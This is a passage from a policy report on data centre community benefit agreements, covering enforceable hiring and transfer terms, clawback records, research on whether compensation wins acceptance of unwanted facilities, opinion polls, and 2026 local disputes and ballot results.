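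- In El Paso, the developer can transfer its duties to affiliates and future owners on notice, with no set period for giving it. Its mortgage lenders have no duties under the agreement.
- Cedar Rapids generally requires its written consent, but makes exceptions for leases and for some transfers to affiliates.

The Cedar Rapids agreement handles foreclosure better. If a lender seizes a phase of the project and passes it to a buyer that doesn't join the agreement, the city can treat that as a default. Lancaster requires the developer to assign its obligations before it hands over the property, so there should be no period when nobody owes them. The rejected Frederick draft probably had the strongest terms on transfers. It would have required the county's approval for a transfer, bound every later owner to the same duties, and made lenders with the power to sell the land rank behind the county.

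The most direct protection is a guarantee signed by the parent company. Without one, the trillion-dollar company named in the press release may have no obligations under the contract.

### Rewriting a hiring promise

The World Resources Institute gives "strive to hire 30% of workers locally" as typical of the language in past agreements. A company could hire nobody from the area and still have striven. A checkable version for a site with about 60 workers might read:

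> From the second year after opening to the twentieth, at least 60 people will work full time at the site, averaged over four quarterly counts. The count includes employees of the owner and its tenants, and contractors based at the site. At least 18 of the 60 must have lived in the county for a year before starting work. An auditor whom the county chooses and the owner pays will check payroll and entry records and publish the totals by 31 March. For each job missing from either total, the county will keep $80,000 of the owner's next tax rebate. The owner may not transfer the site until the new owner accepts these duties in writing.

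The quarterly average stops a company from hiring people just for the day of the count. Contractors count only if they are based at the site, which leaves out a technician who visits once a month. Requiring a year of prior residence excludes people who moved to the county for the job. The $80,000 matches the pay the company saves, which is enough when the audit is reliable. The rebate serves as the security.

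A lawyer would need to review the residence rule. In a 1984 case about Camden, New Jersey, the US Supreme Court held that a city's hiring preference for its own residents can be challenged as discriminating against people from other states. A safer term might require the company to advertise through a local job centre first and report how many applicants it interviewed and hired. The St. Louis terms similarly apply the city's existing First-Source ordinance, which gives residents priority for entry-level jobs.

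### Do governments take the money back?

There is almost no record of enforcement at data centres. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists knew of no data centre that had ever closed, so terms such as Marysville's lien remain untested. Most job minimums are also too recent for anyone to have fallen short of them.

Other industries have a longer record of such promises. Good Jobs First surveyed state subsidy programmes in 2012 and found that most had some penalty for companies that fell short of their commitments. It also found that many agencies did not verify what companies reported, and that many officials could choose whether to apply the penalty.

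Ohio used a clawback against General Motors, which closed its Lordstown car plant in 2019 after agreeing to keep it open for years longer. The state could have demanded repayment of about $60 million in tax credits. In 2020 it settled for $28 million and a promise of $12 million in local investment. The state recovered nearly half the credits in cash, but a company that expects to bargain afterwards will treat the written penalty as a starting point for negotiation.

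Wisconsin found it easier to withhold money than to recover it. Under its contract with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, the state owed tax credits only after the company had hired people. Foxconn needed at least 520 eligible employees at the end of 2019 and had 281, so the state refused to pay. Local governments in Mount Pleasant had less protection because they had already borrowed to buy land and build roads for the factory. Microsoft later took over part of the site for data centres.

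Oracle's office campus in Nashville is often cited against technology companies, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifton writes that Oracle received more than $65 million to create nearly 6,000 jobs there, reported only 637 after three years, and could not be made to repay because the commitment was not binding. The 637 figure comes from a state legislator's criticism of the company, and Oracle's original announcement set 2031 as the date for its full hiring target. A low count after three years is a warning, but it doesn't prove that Oracle broke a condition or that Tennessee tried to reclaim the money and failed.

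Officials have reasons not to enforce a clause even when they can. Clawing back money shows publicly that the deal they approved went wrong, and the company may threaten to cancel its next phase. In Los Angeles, AEG went years without publishing the wage reports its CBA required. An automatic reduction in a rebate helps because it takes effect unless an official acts to stop it.

### Would strict terms drive investors away?

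Companies can respond to strict terms by promising less. Suppose a company expects to create 100 jobs but sees a 30 per cent chance that it will need only 60. If the penalty is $80,000 a year for each missing job, promising 100 would cost the company an average of 0.3 × 40 × $80,000, or $960,000 a year. It could sensibly promise 60 instead, or ask for another $960,000 a year in tax relief.

A host loses little if a company promises less because the promise is enforceable. For example, a council is better off with an enforceable promise of 60 jobs than an unenforceable promise of 100. A company that expects to keep its promise risks little by accepting a penalty, so strict terms should mainly deter companies that don't expect to keep theirs.

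Some results depend on things the company doesn't control, such as a utility that connects the power two years late or an assessor who values the servers below the forecast. A penalty for those results makes the company insure the host against bad luck, and the company will want to be paid for that. Strict terms therefore make most sense for noise, water use, reporting and scheduled payments, which the company largely controls. Promises about jobs and tax revenue need some allowance, such as a longer deadline if the grid connection is late.

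Little evidence shows whether strict terms deter data centres. The City of St. Louis believes its terms are the only ones of their kind for a data centre that receives no local tax incentives, and the developer accepted them in principle. But $2,000 per job is a mild penalty, so the developer's acceptance doesn't show that one would accept a severe penalty. St. Louis also has the power lines, buildings and fibre connections of a large city. A remote county competing with a dozen others for the same campus has less bargaining power.

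Strict terms are riskier for both sides in contracts this long, because nobody knows how many people a data centre will need in 2045. The Federation of American Scientists advises governments not to grant tax relief for more than five years without a chance to reopen negotiations. The World Resources Institute cites the Stillwater Good Neighbor Agreement, which covers mines in Montana and which the parties have amended several times as operations changed. But reopening a contract can hurt the host, because the company may ask for a lower job minimum or a higher water limit. A host can reduce that risk with a contract that lists which terms are open to review and keeps the existing ones in force until both sides agree on new ones.

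## Does compensation make people accept an unwanted facility?

A scheduled cash payment backed by a letter of credit is about the firmest promise a host can get, but it may not change anyone's mind about the data centre. Researchers have studied for decades whether compensation makes people accept unwanted facilities, mostly nuclear waste sites, landfills, prisons and power lines. The evidence is much less encouraging than economic theory, which predicts that a large enough payment will win people over.

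### The economic argument

Suppose a facility is worth $10 million to its owner and customers, and 1,000 households live nearby. The nuisance costs 950 of them $1,000 each. The other 50 live beside the fence and lose $30,000 each. The losses total $2.45 million, so the owner could compensate everyone in full and still be more than $7.5 million ahead. In general, a payment r leaves a household no worse off if:

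r ≥ e − b

Here e is the harm the household suffers from the facility and b is any benefit it gets. If the total gain exceeds the sum of these payments, some set of payments would leave every household better off.

Finding that set of payments is difficult. Paying every household $3,000 would cost $3 million, more than all the losses combined, yet each of the 50 nearest households would still be $27,000 worse off. The owner doesn't know how much each household would lose, and residents may not know either until the fans are running. Anyone expecting a payment also has a reason to exaggerate their loss.

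The argument also leaves open who has the right to refuse. Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, points out that a benefit-cost test shows only that the winners could compensate the losers, not whether they should. In 1986 the economists Robert Cameron Mitchell and Richard Carson proposed giving communities a right to refuse hazardous waste facilities, which would force developers to offer terms the community would accept. But a right held by the community doesn't protect each household. In the example, the 950 households that would gain $2,000 each from the equal payment could outvote the 50 that would lose.

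Residents also have to believe that the money will arrive and that the harm will be no worse than the developer forecast. If they doubt the noise forecast, they can't estimate e, so they can't tell whether a payment is enough. Finally, the theory assumes that an offer of money doesn't change how people see the facility.

### The Swiss repository surveys

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested that last assumption in Switzerland, which was looking for a site for a nuclear waste repository. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), they reported on interviews with 305 residents of a possible host community. Of these, 50.8 per cent said they would accept the repository. When the interviewers repeated the question and added that parliament had decided to compensate all residents, acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent.

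The offers ranged from about $2,000 to $6,500 per person per year, and the amount made no difference. The interviewers then offered up to $8,700 to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another survey of 206 residents.

The fall is too large to ignore, but the interviewers asked the same people both questions, and no comparison group was asked twice without an offer of money. Some respondents may have had second thoughts, or may have taken the repeated question as a hint that something was wrong.

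### Duty, danger and bribery

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed the fall to motivational crowding out, in which an offer of money makes people less willing to accept something out of civic duty. A resident may reason that the country's waste has to go somewhere and that her community should do its part. An offer of $3,000 makes her see this as a sale rather than a duty, and she may think the price is too low.

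Another resident may take an offer of thousands of dollars a year as a sign of danger, though when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, few respondents saw a link between the payment and the risk. Others may think the repository is safe but object to the offer as a bribe. In a related article, *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (1996), Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger reported that 83 per cent of those who rejected the money said they could not be bribed.

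A developer would need to respond differently to each objection. Paying for something the whole community shares might preserve a sense of civic duty better than sending cheques. Independent safety evidence could reassure people who suspect danger. If a payment looks like a bribe, a law that sets the same rate for every host before anyone votes may help.

A larger experiment in Germany compared payments to households with payments to communities. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, adapted Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's model of a resident who decides how strongly to support a project. A payment r changes her support s by:

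ds/dr = (pₛ + mₛᵣ) ÷ D

Here pₛ is how much her extra support raises the chance that the project goes ahead and the money arrives. The term mₛᵣ is how much the payment changes her civic motive for giving that support, and D is positive. If money doesn't affect her civic motive, mₛᵣ is zero and a payment raises her support. If it weakens that motive by more than pₛ, the payment lowers her support.

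The researchers asked 6,568 people how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on an overhead power line in their neighbourhood. They told everyone that Germany's shift to renewable energy required new lines. One randomly chosen group heard nothing about payment. Another heard that the community would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year for each household and would be legally required to spend the money on nature and landscape. A third group heard that their own household would receive one of those sums. The table shows the share who said they would vote for the line.

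| Yearly payment | To the community | To the household |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Payments to the community had no statistically significant effect on support. Household payments of €100 and €250 lowered support by about 5 percentage points, while the fall at €500 was not statistically significant. All these effects are far smaller than the Swiss fall of 26 points. When the researchers left out city residents, who are unlikely to get a power line, none of the effects was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that modest payments fail to raise support than that they reduce it.

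The researchers also asked opponents for their reasons. Only 10 per cent said the offer was too low, while 54 per cent gave priority to an untouched landscape. About 37 per cent took the payment as a sign of negative consequences, and the share was almost the same whether the money was for the community or the household. Suspicion of danger therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two kinds of payment. Crowding out could explain it, but the researchers didn't measure civic motive directly, and their model predicted that community payments would raise support, but those payments did not.

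### When payments help

Offers of payment made little difference in Nevada, where the federal government wanted to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 residents of the state and 1,201 people nationwide. Offering residents a rebate of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition, even though the largest offer totalled $100,000.

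The danger people saw in the repository, especially to future generations, mattered more. Their view of that danger depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. A rebate does not help someone born two centuries from now or give residents a reason to think the department is competent. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that the public must be convinced of the site's safety before anyone discusses compensation.

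Payments have a better record with facilities that people fear less. In *The role of compensation in siting hazardous facilities*, Kunreuther and Easterling (1996) concluded that compensation can win acceptance for landfills and prisons, but has serious limits when people see a facility as especially risky or doubt its legitimacy. For those cases, they suggested independent inspections and giving local people the power to shut the facility down. They proposed settling the safety standards first, then looking for a volunteer host and negotiating compensation.

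Data centre agreements rarely give hosts that kind of control. St. Louis would come closer than most, because it could revoke a building's occupancy permit.

A safety measure can also make people less willing to accept a facility. Jenkins‐Smith and Kunreuther (2001), in *Mitigation and Benefits Measures as Policy Tools for Siting Potentially Hazardous Facilities*, interviewed 1,234 randomly selected Americans about a landfill, a prison, an incinerator or a nuclear waste repository. They presented safety measures and benefits in different orders and recorded who changed their mind. Some measures that sounded reassuring lowered acceptance because people did not find them credible. The order also affected acceptance in ways that surprised the researchers, so the experiment does not support a rule of always mentioning safety first.

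They found that the most successful benefits appeared to address the concern the facility had caused. The home buyout option in Festus does this, but the recreation centre in Saline does not.

Compensation has a long history, but a 2012 review by psychologists at Leiden University in the Netherlands found few empirical studies of whether it works. The group then ran three experiments on offering cash to a local community and concluded that monetary compensation can increase public support. *Can Monetary Compensation Ease the Siting of CCS Projects?* (ter Mors, Terwel and Zaal, 2014) applied the results to carbon capture and storage, which buries carbon dioxide underground. In another account of the group's research, ter Mors, Terwel and Daamen list as an open question whether the timing of the offer, before or after the siting decision, makes a difference. Data centre developers would benefit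 from an answer, since some make offers only after opposition appears.

Results also differ between countries. Simora and colleagues cite a study by Cohen and others that found community payments slightly raised acceptance in most European Union countries but lowered it in Germany.

Wind farms are a useful comparison because payments to their neighbours are often routine. In Britain, onshore wind farms usually pay £5,000 a year per megawatt, or £500,000 a year for a 100-megawatt farm. A standard rate should look less like a bribe, because developers don't raise it when opposition grows. Simora and colleagues cite English research by Benjamin Walker and others for the view that people may reject a payment they see as a bribe, and for the advice to emphasise community benefits. But legal rules may not remove all suspicion. The Germans who were offered a community payment knew that the law governed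 how it could be spent, and more than a third of the opponents among them still took it as a bad sign.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

If acceptance depends partly on trust, how quickly a company can earn trust matters more than how much it pays. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, because people notice a definite event such as an accident more than a year of safe operation. He also argued that distrust sustains itself, because people avoid those they distrust and so miss evidence that might change their minds.

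Slovic asked 103 students to rate how imaginary news reports about a nuclear power station would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much stronger effect than good news. The only good news with a large effect was that a local advisory board had the legal power to close the plant. This fits Kunreuther and Easterling's suggestion of giving communities the power to shut a facility down. It also suggests that residents may trust a company more if they do not have to rely on its goodwill.

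The experiment doesn't fully establish the asymmetry, because the good and bad reports were not equally important. A cover-up is a bigger event than a clean inspection, so it would affect trust more even if people weighed good and bad news equally. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) later tested the idea with news about genetically modified food in Britain, and found that people's reactions depended on their existing views of it. If the same is true of data centres, good news will do little to increase trust in a distrusted company, while a trusted one might keep its trust through a short run of bad news.

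Distrust can also spread from one project to another. Slovic, Flynn and Layman argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* that the mishandling of waste from military sites had contributed to deep distrust of the later civilian programme. Residents could likewise distrust a data centre developer with a clean record because another company imposed a non-disclosure agreement in the next county.

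### Polls about data centres

Research on compensation for data centres is much newer and consists mainly of national opinion polls, and few of the respondents live in communities that host one. Bove (2026) reports a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which only 8 per cent of opponents lived near a data centre.

Polls differ widely on how many people oppose a local data centre. A Gallup telephone poll of 1,000 adults in March 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026) found that 71 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant (Government Technology's *Would you rather live by a nuclear power plant*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* puts opposition at 61 per cent in August, up 12 points since February and March, which implies about 49 per cent around the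 time of Gallup's poll.

Part of that 22-point gap may come from wording, since Gallup asked specifically about AI data centres. Polls also differ in how easily people can say they have no opinion. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports a later survey in which 46 per cent were opposed and 26 per cent in favour, leaving more than a quarter on neither side. Data centres had the least support of the ten kinds of development in that survey. Since results vary this much when no money is offered, measuring the effect of a payment requires a comparison group that answers the same question without the offer.

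The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 American adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a data center in their local area. It asked those people to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every local resident, then asked what rebate would make them "willing to say that you support the construction". The median answer was $10,000, and 22 per cent would require more than $1 million.

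Taken at face value, the answers imply that a $10,000 rebate would win over half of the non-supporters and bring total support to nearly 60 per cent. The institute calculates that paying this to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 12 times what Lancaster is due to receive. The median amount people wanted also rose with income, from $10,000 in households earning less than $75,000 a year to $50,000 in those earning more than $150,000. A flat offer would therefore win more support in a poor town than in a rich one, even if both expected the same harm.

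The survey cannot show whether money crowds out support, because the researchers asked the price question only of people who did not already support the data centre. Supporters who found the rebate insulting could not say so. People may also reject or haggle over a real offer at the price they named in the survey.

Tax cuts get a similar response. Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that monitors corporate influence, describes a poll by the political analyst David Shor in which 31 per cent supported a local AI data centre and 44 per cent opposed it. When the question included a promise of a 10 per cent cut in property taxes, support rose to 59 per cent and opposition fell to 18 per cent. The group objects that the size of the cut seems invented. A huge, fully taxed campus might pay for such a cut in a small county, but data centres supplied only 7 per cent of local tax revenue in Prince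 William County, which has many of them. The poll therefore shows how people respond to a large and certain tax cut, which few hosts could guarantee.

Safety rules may also reduce opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which opposition was 57 per cent when the data centre came with no AI-specific rules and 38 per cent when it came with safety rules. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and part of the 19-point difference could come from the wording, since telling people that a facility has no such rules may alarm them. Still, the rules offered residents no money, and the difference was about three-quarters as large as the 26-point fall in opposition in Shor's poll.

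Rainey Center, a policy group, tested messages instead of offers. After hearing that data centres can recycle their cooling water, 37 per cent of voters said they had become more supportive and 6 per cent less, a net effect of 31 points. A message about community benefits had a net effect of 28 points. These figures don't measure how much overall support changed, because people who already liked data centres could say they now liked them more, and people often tell pollsters that a positive statement has persuaded them.

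### What residents want to avoid

Choosing useful compensation requires knowing what bothers people, and the polls disagree about this too. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 58.8 per cent would think about higher energy or water prices, compared with 27.1 per cent for jobs and 26.7 per cent for tax revenue. Based on these answers, a credit on electricity bills looks like the best offer.

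Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 people from November 2025, in which about two-thirds expected a data centre to raise electricity prices. However, their views on its effect on the community's quality of life were twice as important as their views on prices in explaining whether they supported it. Many people may complain about bills but decide based on whether they want to live near the building. If so, quieter fans or a greater distance from homes could persuade more of them than a bill credit would.

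Repeating the economic benefits may do little to win acceptance. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults in January and found that people viewed data centres' effects on local jobs and tax revenue more positively than their effects on the environment, household bills and nearby quality of life. A resident may already believe the developer's claims about tax revenue and still oppose the project because of the noise.

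None of these pollsters tested whether people respond differently when a promise is enforceable. A researcher could test this by offering two random groups the same noise limit and payment. One group would hear that an independent engineer would publish noise readings and the city would fine the company for each breach, while the other would hear only that the company had promised to comply. Asking both groups about trust as well as support would show whether enforceable terms change people's view of the company or only of the deal.

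### Simulated residents and Reddit posts

Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, had AI models answer a questionnaire as 1,000 simulated residents of Taylor County, Texas (county seat Abilene), with characteristics matched to census data. With OpenAI's GPT-5, 43.6 per cent of the simulated residents viewed a proposed 100-megawatt data centre positively, 54.2 per cent were neutral and almost none opposed it. National polls of real people show far more opposition.

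The answers also depended on the model. About 40 per cent of the residents simulated by GPT-5 distrusted the government's ability to regulate the data centre, but almost none of those simulated by Alibaba's Qwen did. Wu and colleagues describe the method as an early screening tool and warn that it may not replace hearing from residents themselves. They did not calibrate the answers against a local survey. A developer might use the method to list likely concerns, but it would be a poor way to decide how much to pay.

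Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used an AI model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centres. Posts against data centres outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to one. People who post on social media are not a representative sample, however, and the classification rules probably inflate the ratio. Any post that raised concerns about water or electricity counted as opposition, even if its author might have accepted a data centre on better terms.

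Arguments about scarce resources made up 42.8 per cent of the opposition material, and complaints about siting processes and secrecy made up 34.2 per cent. A community fund does not address a complaint about secrecy, and it could give people more reason to complain if officials negotiated it in private.

### How far the waste site evidence applies

A data centre's physical harms are closer to those of an ordinary factory than a nuclear waste site. In an older American survey described by Resources, most people would accept an industrial plant or a coal-fired power station about nine miles from home, but a nuclear power station or a hazardous waste site only at 50 miles. Nine per cent would not accept the industrial facilities at any distance, compared with 29 per cent for the nuclear and waste facilities. Neighbours can hear and measure a data centre's hum, and the harm mostly stops if the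 building closes. These differences suggest that compensation should work better for data centres than it did at Yucca Mountain.

Civic duty is also likely to matter less for data centres. Swiss residents could see the repository as their share of a national burden, but few people feel obliged to host servers for Amazon. An offer of money may therefore be less likely to turn residents against a data centre, because they have less sense of duty to lose. They could still see the offer as a bribe, especially if it arrives shortly before a vote.

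The main reason to doubt that compensation will make people accept data centres is legitimacy. Kunreuther and Easterling found that compensation has limits both when people fear a facility and when they question its legitimacy, and many residents question the secrecy around data centres and the industry they serve. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The researchers concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but used data centres to judge the AI industry as a whole.

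Other evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the YouGov survey, told Harvard's Salata Institute that Americans judge data centres much like other large industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens. In the Gallup poll, 50 per cent of opponents mentioned local resources and only 14 per cent expressed negative views of AI. The Annenberg researchers found that opinions of AI stayed stable while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, so growing hostility to AI is unlikely to explain that rise. Compensation might therefore win over people whose objections are local, but it would do little to persuade people who don't want AI built anywhere.

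A payment that persuades people to accept a facility might not increase their trust. Most of these researchers asked only about acceptance. Also, 22 per cent of the Germans who answered the power line question were unsure how they would really vote. A resident could take $10,000 because she trusts the company, or because she expects the data centre to be built anyway and wants something in return. The money may appeal most to people who distrust the company, since a rebate paid before construction doesn't depend on the company keeping later promises about noise or jobs.

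## What happened where data centre developers offered money?

Most of the offers in these surveys were hypothetical, but several American host communities have now received real ones, and their officials, courts and voters have responded. The four best-known offers differ in who gets the money and what has to happen before it is paid.

| Host | Who would benefit | Condition | Latest known outcome |
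|---|---|---|---|
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | Every eligible household, the township and local projects | For households, the first building must receive its occupancy certificate | Court dispute unresolved in late September 2026 |
| Frederick County, Maryland | A school, parks, farmland, job training and others | The county must sign an agreement and approve a revised plan | County executive rejected it in September 2026 |
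| Saline, Michigan | Users of the city's recreation centre | None reported | Data centre under construction |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | Teachers | None reported | Teachers received the bonuses |

### Hazle Township: $10,000 for each household

NorthPoint Development offered money to Hazle's households only after it had lost a vote. The company wants to build 15 data centre buildings on 1,280 acres. In November 2025 the township's supervisors unanimously rejected the plan in front of more than 200 residents, according to Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025). NorthPoint appealed to the county court. In May 2026, while the appeal was pending, it made its first offer, a $30 million fund partly to offset short-term increases in residents' electricity bills, according to the Dallas Post's *Hazle Township data center developer announces community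 development package*.

A judge then gave the company another route to approval. Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules* reports that the judge told the township's zoning hearing board to consider the project as a special exception, a use the zoning code allows only if it meets certain conditions. In June the township paused data centre approvals for 180 days while it wrote new rules.

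Later that month NorthPoint raised its offer to $165 million. Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* sets out the terms. Eligible households would share $45 million in grants of $10,000 each, and another $15 million would pay for training, arts, recreation and youth programmes. The township would receive $7 million a year for 15 years, or $105 million, which it could spend on a police force or lower rubbish collection fees. At a 4 per cent discount rate, the township's payments are worth about $78 million today, or $17,000 for each of the roughly 4,500 households, which is more than the $10,000 each would receive directly.

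No household would receive its cheque until the first building had an occupancy certificate, so residents would live through at least the first round of construction before they were paid. They would get nothing if the project stopped before then. NorthPoint called its financial commitments binding, but it did so in a company announcement, which is not a contract. Some of its other promises would also be hard to check. For example, it said that noise at the property line would not exceed that of a household dishwasher, but gave no figure in decibels.

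Some residents called the household payment a bribe. NorthPoint's chief marketing officer, Brent Miles, presented it as an answer to "What's in it for me?", according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). Ed Parks, who lives in a community next to the site, said the company was trying to divide people like him from those a couple of miles away. An equal payment carries that risk because the distant households may outvote the nearest ones.

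The offer is worth about two months' income to Hazle's median household, which earns about $60,000 a year. It equals the median amount that non-supporters named in the University of Virginia survey. However, the survey's rebate was for every resident, while NorthPoint offered one payment per household, so a family of four would get $2,500 per person.

Nobody has reported a poll of Hazle, so the effect of the offer is unknown. TechSpot describes some interest and many refusals, but a few interviews can't show how opinion divides among 4,500 households. In late September, TechSpot reported that the court dispute was unresolved. The township's pause was due to run until December.

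### Frederick County: $110 million and no referendum

Frederick County's own administration negotiated its package with the developer Catellus, but the county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, rejected it 13 days after announcing it. Catellus had offered the following, according to Conduit Street:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Community centre and recreation space | $40 million |
| Renovation of Carroll Manor Elementary School | $30 million |
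| Job training and technical education | $14.5 million |
| Preservation of farmland | $10.5 million |
| Earth banks, planting and trails around the site | $10 million |
| Community solar project to lower local energy bills | $5 million |
| Fire engine | $1 million |

These total $111 million. On the day Fitzwater rejected the deal, Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* relayed a report by The Information that this was the largest such package so far. NorthPoint's June offer to Hazle was more than $50 million larger. Catellus projected that the finished campus would bring the county about $215 million a year in taxes and fees, so the whole Frederick package was worth about six months of that revenue.

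The dispute had begun over a different piece of land. In January 2026 the county council passed an ordinance that rezoned 838 acres of farmland for data centres and created a 2,614-acre zone where companies could build them. Opponents petitioned for a public vote on the ordinance. Local radio reporter Jimmy Key wrote in *Frederick County Board of Elections Approves Petition for Data Center Referendum* that their committee recruited 275 volunteers in its first three weeks and needed about 15,000 signatures. Kathy Cornwell reported in *Data Center Expansion on Frederick County Ballot* that it collected more than 20,000.

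Landowners and data centre companies went to court to stop the vote. Judge James Bonifant ruled that, under the county's charter, a zoning ordinance is not a law that voters can overturn, as Conduit Street's *Judge Quashes Frederick Data Center Referendum Petition* (2026) explains. He also found that the petition did not give the full and accurate text of the ordinance. In *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026), the Supreme Court of Maryland upheld his judgment on 30 June, the same day it heard the case.

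Fitzwater announced the package two months later. It could not have settled the petitioners' complaint, because it applied only to the site of a former aluminium smelter, where the county had already approved data centres. Frederick County told residents that the deal would update a 2021 development agreement, so rejecting it did not cancel the earlier approval. The county turned down a deal that offered money and a smaller version of the project in exchange for freezing its land-use rules for years.

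Residents had some influence over the package. A county working group recommended in 2024 that developers provide community benefits, and in February 2026 the county held public listening sessions where residents could suggest how to spend a developer's money. But Frederick County's *County Announces Next Steps on Critical Digital Infrastructure Overlay Zone* shows that officials scheduled those sessions for after the council had finished work on the new zone, which determined where developers could build.

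### Gifts in Michigan and Louisiana

The $10 million gift in Saline, Michigan, has a clearer result, because the recreation centre will get a new pool deck and lazy river. The money goes to the city, although the data centre is in neighbouring Saline Township. The gift equals about 0.02% of the data centre's $43 billion cost. Construction had passed one million hours of work by August 2026, according to a local news report that Hoplamazian cites. The project is therefore going ahead, but this doesn't show that the gift helped. No published poll shows what people in the city or the township now think of the companies.

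Teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, received $50,000 bonuses that Hoplamazian describes as "from Meta", without explaining how the money reached them. Meta may have paid the bonuses directly, or the school system may have funded them from taxes on the company's project. Louisiana school boards can levy their own sales taxes, and large construction projects use a lot of taxable material.

The difference matters to the teachers and to other hosts because the school system has a right to tax revenue, whereas a gift depends on the company's willingness to give again. Sales tax from construction would still fall once the building work ended. If the bonuses did come from tax, they are an argument for taxing data centres rather than accepting donations from them.

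Developers have also offered things other than cash. In Florida, the developers of a data centre called Project Tango proposed to hide it behind a small forest of pines, palms and native shrubs, but the project still failed.

### Is there a satisfied host?

Hosts that approved a project are easier to find than hosts whose residents were pleased with the result. In Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, supervisors voted two to nothing for the data centre project that came with a $14 million community benefits agreement. WHP 580 reports that they did so despite public opposition. This vote and the council's approval in Festus, Missouri, are evidence of what officials were willing to accept, but tell us little about how residents felt.

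Other hosts have had too little time to judge their deals. Lancaster's agreement, for example, is only about a year old. Loudoun County has collected large sums in tax for much longer, but many of its residents don't want more data centres, so it is not a clear example of lasting satisfaction.

### What voters decided

Where voters have had a direct say, they have chosen restrictions. In June 2026 Monterey Park, California, became the first American city to ban data centres by popular vote, with 86 per cent in favour, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Port Washington, Wisconsin, took a narrower step in April, when 66 per cent of voters supported requiring public approval before the city can offer a data centre developer any tax incentive. The city can still accept a data centre that pays its full taxes, or offer an incentive that residents consider worthwhile.

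Miklian, the University of Oslo researcher who counted the restrictions across the country, identified 42 questions about data centres on local ballots in November 2026. Most of the questions proposed restrictions, and voters passed them. His summary says that voters rejected all 42 "data center proposals", which could wrongly suggest that 42 developers had asked for permission and lost.

| What the question proposed | Number | Result |
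|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, pauses or conditions on developers | 26 | All passed |
| Binding permission for development, or terms for a project | 6 | All failed |
| Advisory support for restrictions | 3 | All passed |
| Advisory support for development | 7 | All failed |

Sources sometimes describe the same ballot question in opposite ways. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, chose the more restrictive option, but the Federation of American Scientists called the question a proposed ban, while Miklian lists it as a request for permission that voters refused.

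The restrictive side won between 60.1 and 88.3 per cent of the vote, with a median of 77.2 per cent. It won in both Republican and Democratic places. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. The restrictive side won 79.7 per cent in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77 per cent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 per cent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7 per cent.

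These 39 electorates are not typical of the country, because a question usually reaches the ballot only where people already care about it. That may be why the median is higher than the 61 to 71 per cent opposition in recent national polls. Miklian also doesn't record which voters had been offered money. The results show that voters there wanted restrictions, but not whether a payment would have changed their minds.

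Voters in Hanover Township, Pennsylvania, rejected a measure to enlarge the township's board of supervisors from three to five members, by 482 votes to 443 in the preliminary count, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Hanover Township supervisors ballot measure fails* (2026). Supporters had hoped a larger board would give residents more say over a proposed 350-megawatt data centre. The result is weak evidence of support for the data centre, because people could have voted against a larger board for many reasons.

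### Do early restrictions stop data centres?

In a wider study, Miklian examined when local resistance succeeds. He combined four public sources into a list of 2,191 data centre projects and matched it to 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. He then compared what happened before and after a company announced a project.

Counties were more likely to adopt their first restriction soon after a project was announced. Across all counties in the comparison, about one in 1,000 did so in any given month. In the first six months after an announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, which adds up to about one extra county in ten over the period. In the next six months, it was only 0.38 points higher. Residents and officials seem to react when they first hear of a project or soon after.

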